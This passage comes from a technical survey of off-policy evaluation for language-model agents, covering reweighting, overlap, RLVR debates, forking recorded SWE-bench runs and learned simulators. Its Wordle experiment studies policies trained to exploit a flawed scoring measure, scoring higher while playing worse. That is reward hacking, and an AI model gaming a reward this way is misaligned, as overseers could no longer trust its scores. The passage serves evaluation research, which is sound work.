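This is 1/(1 + 0), or 1, for both cards after a bet, and 0 after a check, because the target never checks. The formula assumes that the opponent can't see the cards and wouldn't change strategy against a new player, and that the evaluator can work out the payoff for cards the player didn't hold. Bowling and colleagues state their theorem for policies that could make every sequence of bets with every card. The logging policy here couldn't do that, but their proof still works as long as it makes each of the target's bets with at least one card. If it had always checked, the record would contain no responses to a bet.

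They tested the method by using a million hands of Texas hold'em played by a program called S2298 to evaluate a different program, CFR8. Errors are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and strong players aim to win more than 50. For a match of 1,000 hands, ordinary reweighting had a typical error of 1,988. Considering every possible private hand reduced it to 270, and adding two further techniques reduced it to 80. Much of this improvement came from reducing noise, but missing overlap also mattered, because S2298 never made some sequences of bets. Ordinary reweighting had a bias of about 200. Considering every possible hand reduced the bias to 12, which was not statistically different from zero.

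The method needs a player whose bets vary with its cards. If a player always bets, an evaluator can't learn from its logged games what happens after a check, however many cards the evaluator considers. Language models don't always vary their play. In *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026), three fairly small models played five games with hidden information. At temperature zero, the model's action never varied in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where a near-optimal strategy would vary its action with the situation. In a larger set of 46 combinations, raising the temperature to 0.2 cut the number with no variation from 16 to 5.

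### Varied sentences in translation logs

*Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* suggests that varied inputs can also provide exploration. A deterministic system always translates a given German sentence the same way, but it may translate the same phrase differently in different sentences. A large log can therefore contain several translations of a phrase, even though it has only one of each whole sentence. To learn from them, a system has to assume that what makes a phrase a good translation in one sentence carries over to others.

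The training results fit this idea. In all but one comparison, systems trained on deterministic logs did not differ significantly from those trained on stochastic logs. For evaluation, however, the researchers used a separate log of 10,000 sentences with randomly sampled translations. Even with this randomness, their estimates of one system's BLEU score were off by 1 to 8 points, although that system was only about 3 points better than the one that produced the log.

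Lawrence and colleagues found that plain weighting rewards a model for copying bad translations. Self-normalizing avoids this, but it works properly only with the total weight over the whole log, and neural networks train on small batches. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) addressed this problem for a network that turns questions into map database queries. They calculated the total with a slightly older copy of the network and updated it from time to time. They also asked people to judge the parts of each query separately, so the network could learn from a query that was only partly right. On a larger log with simulated feedback, training improved the accuracy of the system's answers by 7.45%. These changes make learning more stable, but they don't add evidence about queries that the system never produced.

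### Adding randomness before recording

A developer who hasn't recorded anything yet can build randomness into the logging policy. Douglas and colleagues calculate how much to use when each outcome is either a success or a failure. If the target policy and the success rates are known, the logging policy that gives the most precise estimate takes each action in proportion to the target policy's probability of taking it, multiplied by the square root of the action's success rate.

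In one of their examples, users accept one recommendation 90% of the time and another 10%, and the target policy shows the popular one in a tenth of cases. The best logging policy shows it in a quarter of cases. With the same number of records, the resulting estimate has about 24% less variance than the average from running the target policy itself. Users also accept more recommendations during data collection.

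This advantage disappears when the target is deterministic. The formula then puts all the probability on the target's own action, so the best way to collect data about the target is to run it. A specially designed log is more useful when there are several candidates to compare or the target doesn't exist yet.

Designing a log also means deciding which actions to leave out. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a policy that concentrated on ten promising ones gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from a policy that chose uniformly. The target policy also used the ten best recommendations. A log this narrow would contain no information about a future policy that preferred other items.

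### One agent, one task, one run

A company with hundreds of bugs could estimate another policy's average value by rotating its agents or having them make occasional random choices. But a single recorded run on one bug comes from one policy, so there is no rotation to use, and it includes no similar bugs on the other side of a threshold. Even if a model's output at temperature zero sometimes varies by accident, one run contains only one of the possible results.

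Random responses from users might help if the agent had offered a developer three patches to choose from, but the repair agent chooses its own commands, so no user could have picked the test it never ran. Hidden information comes closest to helping because a file system, like the poker opponent, responds only to what the agent does, not why. If a stronger agent would have issued the same commands for better reasons, it would have earned the recorded score. This no longer helps once the stronger agent would have issued a different command.

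Even when outside randomness lets us work out the target policy's average value, we may still not know what that policy would have scored in a particular run. Suppose the player in a recorded hand of the card game checked with the low card, where the target policy would have bet. That bet would have either won one chip or lost two, but the record doesn't show which because the opponent never had to respond to a bet.

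## How far can a stochastic policy's runs be reweighted towards a stronger policy?

If the logging policy makes random choices, those choices provide the randomness an evaluator needs. Some runs will go better than others, and the evaluator can use the record to estimate how a policy would do if it took the actions from the better runs more often.

### Favoring what scored well

Reward tilting is one way to define such a policy. The tilted policy takes each action a with a probability proportional to

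μ(a) · exp(score of a / β)

where μ(a) is the logging policy's probability and β is a positive number that controls the strength of the tilt. A large β barely changes the policy. As β approaches 0, the policy concentrates on the best action that the logging policy might take.

Suppose the repair agent writes a whole patch in one go, and 10% of its patches fix the bug. A fix scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The tilted policy fixes the bug 23% of the time with β = 1 and 86% with β = 0.25. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty from the reward for departing from the original model. With the usual penalty, the tilted policy is the exact optimum.

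Best-of-n sampling is simpler. The agent makes n independent attempts and keeps the best one, which requires a way to recognize it, such as a set of tests. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, eight attempts all fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so the best of eight succeeds with probability of about 0.57.

If the agent succeeds with probability 0, no value of n helps, and neither does tilting, because it multiplies 0 by a finite number. A deterministic policy gives one action a probability of 1 and every other action 0, so tilting and rescaling leave its probabilities unchanged.

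### Skill or luck

In the patch example, each action had a fixed score. Suppose instead that an agent can take a safe option that always scores 0.5, or a gamble that scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The logging policy takes each option half the time and averages 0.40, and a stronger policy would gamble less often.

Someone who has only the recorded runs might tilt each run by the score it happened to get. With β = 0.25, this gives:

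| What happened | Share of recorded runs | exp(score / β) | Share after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 50% | 7.4 | 30% |
| Gamble, won | 15% | 54.6 | 67% |
| Gamble, lost | 35% | 1 | 3% |

The tilted runs average 0.82, but no policy can average more than 0.5 in this environment. The gamble wins 96% of the time in the tilted runs, compared with 30% in the actual environment. A policy that gambled as often as the tilted runs do, about 70% of the time, would average 0.36, which is worse than the logging policy.

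Tilting a run by its own score changes the environment's probabilities as well as the policy's, so the result describes a luckier environment rather than a stronger policy. Importance weights avoid this mistake because they depend only on the policies' action probabilities. The evaluator should tilt each action by its average score, which gives a policy that gambles 31% of the time and averages 0.44.

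The mistake is easiest to see with a deterministic policy. If the logging policy always gambles, tilting its runs raises the share of wins from 30% to 96% without changing the policy. Similarly, in a deterministic environment with many bugs, tilting runs by score makes easy bugs more common.

Best-of-n sampling can also select lucky runs. This is legitimate if the repair agent can attempt a bug eight times and submit whichever patch passes the tests, because a patch found by luck still fixes the bug. But if the agent gets only one attempt, the best of eight recorded runs overstates what it can do.

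Researchers can make the same mistake when they choose among trained policies. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 experiment, a small language model played the word-guessing game Wordle, and the author wanted a policy that scored higher on a flawed measure of success while playing worse. One candidate passed the test because its true score was 0.051 lower than the original model's. When the author repeated the training and used a less noisy comparison, the differences were −0.002 and +0.002. The author concluded the original result was luck and withdrew it.

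### Does training only reweight?

The score on a math problem with a checkable answer depends only on what the model writes, so luck in the environment has little effect. Such problems are therefore a good test of whether a stronger policy is just a reweighted version of a weaker one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model tries many problems, and training reinforces the answers that pass an automatic check.

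Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mainly reweights the base model's runs. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but worse with many attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind a base model's correct answers to 25 problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one answer had valid reasoning.

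Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also conclude that training mainly brings out existing abilities. Training raised their small model's single-attempt accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the model could already solve 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts before training. That share also rose to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues found that training usually reduced it.

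Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested whether the base models' lead at high numbers of attempts was more than noise. Among nine public models, only one narrowly met the statistical criterion, and none did after correction for multiple tests. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison, because base models tend to write longer answers and reach the limit more often. With a generous limit and 1,060 new problems, two small models fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two larger ones showed no clear loss.

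There is also evidence that training can let a model solve problems that its base model fails. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the gain does not show in the total. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that ordinary training lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%.

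A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so 256 failures don't prove that its chance of success is zero. A solution that seems new after training may therefore be one the model could already produce, but very rarely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how small improvements can make such a solution common. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time. The model could already do every step, but a record of a few hundred attempts from before training might not contain a complete solution.

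Training also doesn't reweight runs exactly as the tilting formula does. If the only scores are 0 and 1, tilting gives two problems with the same initial success rate the same new rate, and never a lower one. Yang found two competition problems that a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other zero times. On the problems it no longer solved, it usually kept giving the same wrong answer.

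A large set of a base model's attempts helps predict what training might bring out, but it doesn't set a reliable upper limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), an overview of the debate, suggests that the effect of training depends on how close a problem is to the edge of the base model's ability. Training cannot make progress where the model never produces a correct answer, but it may lead to new behavior where the model occasionally succeeds.

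### What a long run costs

Even when overlap holds, a target policy's runs may be too rare in the record to be useful. Suppose a deterministic target policy runs for 50 steps, and the logging policy takes the target's action with probability 0.8 at each step. The chance that a recorded run matches the target at every step is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000.

A matching run has a weight of 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000, and every other run has a weight of 0. A single run therefore gives an estimate of either 0 or about 70,000 times its score, although the true value lies between 0 and 1. This estimate is unbiased, because the rare huge values balance the zeros, but it is too noisy to be useful. If every run scored 1, the plain estimate would need about 7 million runs to reach a standard error of 0.1.

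The cost grows exponentially with the number of steps. At 10 steps, about 1 run in 9 would match, while at 100 steps the figure would be 1 in 5 billion. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a general bound on the error of whole-run weighting, which is proportional to

√(C^H / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of runs and C is the largest ratio of target to logging probability at any step. The bound stays manageable only if C is very close to 1. If the logging policy agreed with the target 98% of the time at each of the 50 steps, about 36% of its runs would match throughout. Reweighting over long runs therefore works best for policies that differ about once per run.

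Effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting. It is the number of runs made by the target policy itself that would be about as informative as the weighted runs, and the usual formula is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size of 1,000 runs is 1,000 if they have equal weights and 1 if one run has all the weight. In the 50-step example, 280,000 recorded runs would have an effective sample size of about 4.

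Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, about exp(D) runs are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the importance weight over runs made by the target policy. In the 50-step example, every run by the target has a log weight of 50 × ln 1.25, or about 11.2, so an accurate estimate needs about 70,000 runs.

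The threshold is less sharp when the weights vary. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples amounts to a logging policy that tosses a fair coin at each of 100 steps and a target policy whose coin lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2, which suggests that about 3,700 runs are needed. However, the log weight varies so much between runs that one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 80 to 180,000 runs. A calculation based on the variance of the weights suggests 2.8 million, which they consider unnecessarily large. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, make the requirement more exact for estimates of rare events. The sample has to be much larger than the weight of a typical relevant draw from the target distribution.

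An evaluator can't safely use the recorded data alone to check whether the sample is large enough. With 7,000 runs of the 50-step task, there is a 90% chance that none of them matches the target. The estimate would then be 0 with an estimated variance of 0, which looks perfectly precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be within that tolerance, however different the two distributions are. They suggest looking instead at the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. This worked better in their examples, although they also construct a case where it fails.

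For single decisions, replacing importance weighting with a better formula may not help much. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017) show in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* that if situations rarely repeat and there is no reliable model of the scores, the worst-case error of importance weighting is within a constant factor of the best possible. A reasonably good model can still reduce the error considerably in practice.

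### Weighting steps or situations instead of whole runs

If the agent earns points during a run, per-reward weighting leaves out the ratios for steps after each reward. In the 50-step example, this lowers the maximum weight on a reward at step 10 from about 70,000 to about 9. It doesn't help if the only score comes at the end, as it does when a repair agent submits a patch.

State-visit weighting goes further by ignoring the order of events. It compares how often the two policies take each action in each state, where a state is a complete description of the current situation. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, define the weight as

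w(s, a) = d(s, a) / q(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the share of the target policy's steps in which it takes action a in state s, and q(s, a) is the corresponding share in the record. Later steps can count for less in both shares. Li and colleagues bound the average squared error by a quantity proportional to the sum of d²/q over all states and actions, divided by the number of runs. The sum is 1 if d and q are equal for every state and action, and it grows as they diverge.

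Jiang and Xie give a simple example of how much this can help. An environment has one state and two actions. The logging policy picks between the actions at random, while the target policy always picks the same one. Over 50 steps, only about 1 run in 10¹⁵ would match the target throughout. But about half of all recorded steps contain the target's action, so its state-visit weight is 2 and the sum of d²/q is also 2. A hundred runs would contain about 2,500 examples of that action.

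The saving depends on several assumptions. What happens next must depend only on the current state and action. The record must cover every state-action pair that the target policy would reach. The evaluator also has to estimate the weights, because how often an untried policy would visit each state is usually unknown. Other methods use the same structure to estimate future scores from each state, but Jiang and Xie point out that choosing a family of models that contains the right answer is often not enough to find it.

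Weighting by state visits doesn't create overlap when the logging policy is deterministic and its action depends only on the state, because the record still contains only one action per state.

The method may not help a stochastic language-model agent much either. If the state includes the whole conversation, two runs that have diverged can never return to the same state, so the method has nothing to combine. An evaluator could define the state as only the current files, but that might omit something that affects what happens next.

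### When the logging policy reacts to its own history

Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves how hard off-policy evaluation can be when part of the state is hidden. An agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical. At each step it can continue in its lane, take a gate to lane 0, or take a gate to lane 1. At the end, it scores 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1.

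Two possible worlds differ only at the first step, where continuing takes the agent into lane 0 in the first world and lane 1 in the second. The target policy always continues, so its average value is 1/4 in the first world and 3/4 in the second.

The logging policy picks each action with probability 1/3 at the first step. After that, it continues with probability 2/3 as long as it has never used a gate. Once it has used one, it chooses the most recent gate again with probability 2/3 and each other action with probability 1/6. At the last step it chooses uniformly, but that choice doesn't affect the score. Every action therefore has probability at least 1/6 after any history, and the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time.

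But any run that uses a gate contains no evidence about which world it came from, because the gate overwrites the effect of the first step. Only runs that always continue are informative. For H steps, their share is

(1/3) × (2/3)^(H − 2)

At 24 steps, this is about 1 run in 22,000. Jajoo proves that the number of runs any method needs grows like (3/2)^H, even if the evaluator fully knows both possible worlds and has unlimited computing power. Identifying the right world 90% of the time takes 43 runs at 4 steps and 143,982 at 24 steps. Simulations at these and other lengths had error rates between 8.6% and 10.2%, close to the predicted 10%.

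Jajoo also ran two comparisons to see what information was missing. Seven new runs by the target policy were enough at any length. Four runs by the logging policy were enough if the record showed which lane the agent was in at the second step.

This is a worst case, and Jajoo doesn't present it as typical of navigation tasks. Few real tasks erase the evidence so completely. But language-model agents usually base their actions on what they have already done, so their logs may not be usable for evaluating another policy even if the agents visit every situation often and have a reasonable chance of taking every action.

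### A better player outside the log's reach

The Wordle experiment shows that coverage can run out quickly even in short games. The author recorded 2,000 games played by a policy that chose random words 15% of the time. With 156 possible words, each had a probability of at least about 0.001, so overlap held for every target policy. The author also ran the target policies directly to check the estimates. The scores below are for colored tiles, under a flawed scheme that scored letters in the wrong place higher than letters in the right place.

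| Target policy | Effective sample size, as a share of the 2,000 games | Estimate from the log | Score when played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different training | 64% | 0.397 to 0.413 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
| Worse player | 12% | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Better player | 3% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Mild exploiter of the scoring | Below 1% | 0.321 | 0.443 |

Whole-run weights gave estimates accurate to within about 0.03 for the two policies with large effective sample sizes. Per-step weights, normalized separately at each turn, gave 0.484 to 0.513 for the slightly different policy. This was much too high because finished games dropped out of the later totals, so the longer games counted too much.

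The better player was much stronger than the logging policy, scoring 0.527 against 0.256 on a measure that rewards solving the puzzle quickly. But its effective sample size was only about 60 games, below the 5% threshold the author had set in advance. The estimate in the table happens to be exactly right, but two other weighting formulas gave 0.444 and 0.716, and the author could tell which was correct only by having the policy play. For another policy, which exploited the flawed scoring more aggressively, the estimate also matched the true score to three decimal places, despite an effective sample size near zero, but the same formula was off by 0.12 for the mild exploiter.

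The better player mostly made plausible guesses, and only about 1% were words that the logging policy would choose almost exclusively through random exploration. But its probabilities differed from the logging policy's, and those differences multiplied over the course of a game. The logging policy's games averaged about five guesses, so the weights could collapse much further in a 50-step task. In this experiment, the log was enough to reject a worse policy but not to confirm a better one. The experiment used one small model and a single random seed, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

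## Can the other policy simply be run from the recorded state?

In the Wordle experiment, the better player's score was uncertain from the log alone, so the author had that player play. An evaluator can often do something similar with a software agent by forking a single run at a recorded step and continuing with the target policy. People call this replay, but they also use the word for two practices that need fewer resources and never run the environment. Both of these can score situations that the target policy would not have reached.

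### What people mean by replay

Suppose a second model has also fixed the repair agent's bug on its own, and its run was logged. An evaluator wants to know what would have happened if the second model had taken over after the repair agent's first edit. Splicing the logs, by using the second model's recorded outputs for everything after the switch, doesn't answer this. The second model produced those outputs while working from the original files and responding to its own earlier actions, but after the switch it would have had to start from the first model's edit. Splicing is safe in benchmarks that use single questions to test routers, which are programs that choose a model for each request.

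Another shortcut keeps the recorded observations and queries the target policy for a new action at each step. At the second step, the target selects a test. The record has no test report, so the evaluator supplies the confirmation that followed the recorded edit. The target must then choose its third action from a history in which a test returned an edit confirmation. If the evaluator shows the target the recorded actions instead of its own, the target must choose after two edits, which it would never have made.

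Querying the target policy on recorded histories is still useful for finding the first divergence and calculating importance weights. But after that divergence, its outputs don't form a run, and the recorded final score is still the score of three edits.

Forking avoids the problem by executing what the target policy chooses. The evaluator restores the files as they were after the first edit, runs the test, and gives the target policy the actual report.

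### How quickly the record stops applying

Gonuguntla's *The Replay Gap* (August 2026) compared forks with spliced logs on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that check each repair. Two Qwen3 language models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, worked on the tasks at temperature zero.

For each task, one model worked until it finished or used up its 50 steps. The experiment then forked its run 30% and 70% of the way through. Each fork began in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment, where a program re-executed the recorded commands up to that step. A model then received the recorded conversation and continued live. At every fork point, the original model and the other model each made one continuation. The original model's continuation is the control, which shows how much would change without switching models, because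 of noise in serving the model or errors in rebuilding the environment.

Six batches of 30 tasks covered three settings and both directions of switching, for about 900 runs in all. The program re-executed 11,702 commands, and only one returned a different success-or-failure code from the original. Matching codes don't prove that the files were identical, but the controls used the same rebuilding procedure, so rebuilding errors can't easily explain a difference between the controls and the switched runs.

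The next table gives the share of the remaining recorded actions that came before the first difference. The record described the new run's situation only for those steps.

| Original run and fork point | Still valid after a switch | Still valid with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 30% | 3% | 27% |
| Small model, 70% | 34% | 63% |
| Large model, 30% | 8% | 74% |
| Large model, 70% | 39% | 86% |

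Little of the record stayed valid after early switches because most of them departed from it immediately. Later switches preserved more, perhaps because the new model inherited nearly complete work. The switch doesn't explain all of the divergence, since only 27% of the early record stayed valid even when the small model continued its own run as a control. Still, switching changed the commands more than the controls did in both directions and at both fork points, by 0.25 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 (identical commands) to 1 (entirely different commands).

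Different commands can lead to the same result, so Gonuguntla also checked whether the bug got fixed. Five switches changed the outcome, and none of the 359 controls did. The small model had failed on two of the tasks. On one of these, the large model fixed the bug when it took over early but not when it took over late. On the other, it fixed the bug from both fork points. On a third task, the large model had succeeded, and the small model failed from both fork points.

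There were almost as many switches as controls, so if switching had no effect, five independent changes in outcome would all occur among the switches about 3% of the time. But the five changes came from only three tasks, and three independent changes would all occur among the switches one time in eight. So the evidence that switching altered outcomes is much weaker than the evidence that it altered actions.

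The spliced-log evaluator predicted the result of each switch from the new model's own complete run on the same task. Its predictions matched the forks in 97% to 100% of cases, but almost every run failed, so always predicting failure would have matched at least as often. The evaluator predicted failure for all three switches that succeeded, and the two switches it predicted would succeed both failed. Always predicting failure would have been right about those two.

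The evaluator's five errors overlap only partly with the five changed outcomes. Three of the errors were the rescues, and the other two were predicted successes that did not happen. The evaluator correctly predicted the two lost repairs, because the small model had also failed that task on its own. The average similarity between the evaluator's predicted patches and the real ones was also low, at 0.11 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when a model's own patch served as the prediction for its control, the similarity was only 0.31 for the small model and 0.53 for the large one.

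The experiment gives little evidence about success rates, because it used one agent program, one benchmark and two compressed models from one family, and the original runs solved only 0% to 3% of their tasks. The set-up probably contributed to these low rates, since *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* reports that an untrained agent using the same 14-billion-parameter model solved about 23% of the full benchmark. Gonuguntla did not test whether spliced logs would lead someone to choose the wrong router. The finding that early switches invalidate most of the record doesn't depend on success rates, but more capable models might agree more often.

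### Is an agent at temperature zero deterministic?

The controls are the restarts described earlier. At temperature zero, one model often repeated its own record and the other rarely did. The models differed in both size and number format, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the different repeat rates.

Rounding is a likely mechanism. A server processes several requests together, and how they are grouped can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the results. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and one changed token can change a command and everything after it. Restarting may add more noise. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Nils Matteson that feeding a model its earlier text again can give slightly different results from continuing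 the original computation. The effect can also show up in benchmark scores. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, repeated evaluations of the same untrained agents at temperature zero had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, which includes noise from the test environment.

Such an agent is strictly a stochastic policy, but the model's token probabilities still can't be used to reweight its runs. An importance weight requires the probability that the system, as served, would take the recorded action, and the smoothing example showed that token probabilities are no substitute. If the model prefers one action to another by 0.75 to 0.25, a rounding error won't reverse that preference, so the system will still take the first action, not take it 75% of the time.

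When two actions are nearly tied, the noise may produce either one, but nobody has recorded how often. The frequency can depend on the hardware and on other users' requests at the time. An evaluator could try to measure it by querying the same model thousands of times at that step under similar conditions. At most steps, every query would return the recorded action, confirming that there is no overlap.

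Liu and colleagues had this problem when they compared their simulator with reweighting. They had recorded their logs at temperature zero, so they used token probabilities as stand-ins for the logging policy's action probabilities. The resulting weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and plain weighting ranked the target policies in nearly reverse order on several tests. The stand-ins worked poorly, but this is little evidence about how reweighting would perform with actual action probabilities.

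In one household task in their logs, the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when it was already at the garbage can. The software found no matching legal command and executed "go to cabinet 1" instead. The true probability of "go to cabinet 1" would therefore have to include the probability of every text that the software converts into it.

### What a fork needs

A fork requires running the target policy live in an environment that can be restored to the recorded state. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* defines a state as restored if any fixed sequence of actions has the same distribution of results from it as from the original state. In a deterministic environment, the results must be identical.

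To get close to this for software repair, the researchers ran each task's known correct patch three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and discarded tasks whose results varied. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from another. They also froze all software package versions and saved the responses to any web requests that the correct patch's tests made. A different policy can still run into the original problem, because it may make a request that has no saved response. The researchers exclude a task when a later run does this.

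Search agents need other things restored. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) save the tool state, the identity of the search index, internal counters and the random-number generator state. They note that live services and irreversible actions would need isolation or a reproducible substitute. For example, a run can't be forked from just before the agent sent an email unless the email went to a simulated recipient.

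Restoration is easiest when the transcript contains everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues study teams of language models in which one writes a plan for solving a math problem and another writes the solution. Each model reads only text in the transcript, so an evaluator can restore the run at any point by supplying the text up to that point. The exact condition is that, whatever message the evaluator inserts, the probabilities of everything that follows are the same given the transcript as given the complete state.

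If a chance event is not in the transcript, an evaluator can draw it again from its proper distribution. The average over many forks will still be right, though individual results will vary more. If something affects the run and nobody has recorded it or can redraw it, the average is not guaranteed to be right. Chen and colleagues give software agents as an example, because text alone doesn't restore files. Gonuguntla dealt with this by rerunning the commands in the transcript, which works as long as they behave the same way each time.

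### What one fork can establish

If the environment and the target policy are deterministic, a single fork at the first divergence gives the target's exact score on that bug. The target would have taken the recorded actions up to that step, so the fork completes the run it would have made from the start. For the repair agent, one fork would replace the interval from 0 to 1 with a single value. If the target diverges at the first step, the fork is a full new run, and the record saves no work.

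A fork after the first divergence shows how the target policy performs when it continues from another policy's work. Most forks in *The Replay Gap* are of this kind, so they help show what happens when you switch models, but not how the new model would have done alone.

When chance is involved, one fork gives only one possible result, so estimating the average takes many forks. Working out what would have happened in the original run under the target policy also requires repeating that run's chance events. Forking a random sample of tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the target policy's average result over all the tasks.

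Much of the 2026 work on forking serves a different purpose, which is to train an agent by finding out which of its actions helped:

| Work | What is restored | Who continues | What the fork compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonuguntla | Files, by re-executing commands | Another model, or the same one as a control | Switching models with not switching |
| *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* | A snapshot of the software environment | The same policy | One action with an alternative |
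| Meng and colleagues | The search tools and their random-number state | The same policy | One search decision with an alternative |
| Chen and colleagues | The text written so far | The same team | One message with alternatives |

When the same policy continues both branches, the difference between their results measures what an action is worth to that policy, but the action may be worth a different amount to a stronger one. For example, a test is valuable only to an agent that reads the report. Adding up the measured value of each better action therefore doesn't give the score of a policy that would take them all.

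Even for a single action, one pair of continuations is weak evidence. If an agent fixes a bug half the time after either of two actions, two independent continuations will have different outcomes half the time, although the actions are equally good. Chen and colleagues tested how many continuations it takes to rank alternative messages in a team of two. With four per message, the ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 new continuations, close to the 0.73 between two such references. When they split the four into halves and compared the rankings from each half, the correlation was 0.64 for the first message in a team of two. It was 0.01 in a chain of ten, where the choice of first message made little difference to the final score. Forks near the start of a long run may therefore need many continuations.

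They also cost time. With up to four forks per run, training in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* took 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 for the same number of runs without forks. Meng and colleagues save work by predicting the value of every decision and forking only a random selection. Their corrected value is

d + (S / q) × (D − d)

where d is the predicted difference in score, q is the probability of choosing that decision for a fork, S is 1 if they fork it and 0 if they don't, and D is the difference they observe. Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the true difference is always 1, and a quarter of such decisions get a fork. The corrected value is 3.4 with a fork and 0.2 without, which averages to 1. In an artificial environment where they could calculate the true values, this reduced the typical error from 0.116 to about 0.067.

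This is the doubly robust method, except that the randomness comes from the evaluator. The logging policy was deterministic, so the evaluator chooses at random what to fork and knows the exact probabilities. The same formula would work for a target policy's average value, with d as the predicted score on a task and D as the score from a fork. A few forks can also narrow bounds on that average.

### Simulating the environment instead

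If nobody can restore the environment, an evaluator can train a model to imitate it. Liu and colleagues' simulator converts each observation into a list of 64 numbers, then translates these into a form the target policy can read. The target policy writes an action, and the simulator predicts the next observation by diffusion, a technique also used in image generators. It starts with random numbers and removes the noise in 50 steps, guided by the history and the action. Other parts of the simulator predict the score and whether the run has ended. The process repeats for up to 30 actions, and the estimate averages 32 or 64 simulated runs.

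Predicting each observation all at once avoids the errors that build up when a language model writes it word by word. Errors can still build up from one observation to the next, and Liu and colleagues do not bound their total.

The simulator was tested on four benchmarks: answering questions, doing science experiments in a text game (ScienceWorld), carrying out household tasks (ALFWorld) and shopping online (WebShop). The target policies were mostly versions of one trained model with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones, so that they differed in strength. The rank correlation between the estimated and true scores, which is 1 when the two orders match perfectly, was between 0.67 and 0.90. These figures are uncertain because most comparisons had only five policies. For one ALFWorld model, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1.

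The estimates were much less accurate as scores:

| Target model | True score, from no random actions to all random | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.165 to 0.065 | 0.508 to 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 to 0.016 | 0.589 to 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, first version | 0.153 to 0.000 | 0.554 to 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, third version | 0.250 to 0.000 | 0.792 to 0.778 |
| WebShop | 0.073 to 0.032 | 0.484 to 0.458 |

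Every estimate is too high, by 0.30 to 0.78. One reason may be that the published algorithm appears to record how closely a simulated run resembles successful runs, rather than the run's predicted score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the values are right.

The two ALFWorld rows also show that comparing models by these estimates can get the ranking wrong as well as the scale. When all the actions are random, it no longer matters which model they replaced, so both rows end with the same policy, which never succeeded. Its estimates are 0.541 and 0.778, and the second is higher than the estimate for the first model at its best.

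The method may distort the simulated environment, because the simulator steers its predictions towards observations after which the target policy would assign high probability to its own later actions. A real test that passes half the time does so regardless of what the agent would do next, but the steered simulator could show too many passes just because the agent behaves more predictably after one. Liu and colleagues argue that, with a perfect model of the log, the steering reproduces the target policy's runs exactly, but their proof drops the logging policy's action probabilities. Under deterministic logging, those probabilities are 1 for the recorded actions, so dropping them there is harmless. But a perfect model of such a log gives a probability of 0 to every run that contains any other action.

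The simulator therefore has to extrapolate wherever the target policy does something new. To vary its training data, Liu and colleagues used two differently worded prompts and, for two of the targets, logs from three models. But on most benchmarks the simulator's list of possible actions comes from the log, so an action missing from the log has no code of its own. On question answering, all searches share one code, whatever the query. Successful runs are also scarce. For the first ALFWorld model, about nine of the 256 logged runs (3.5%) succeeded.

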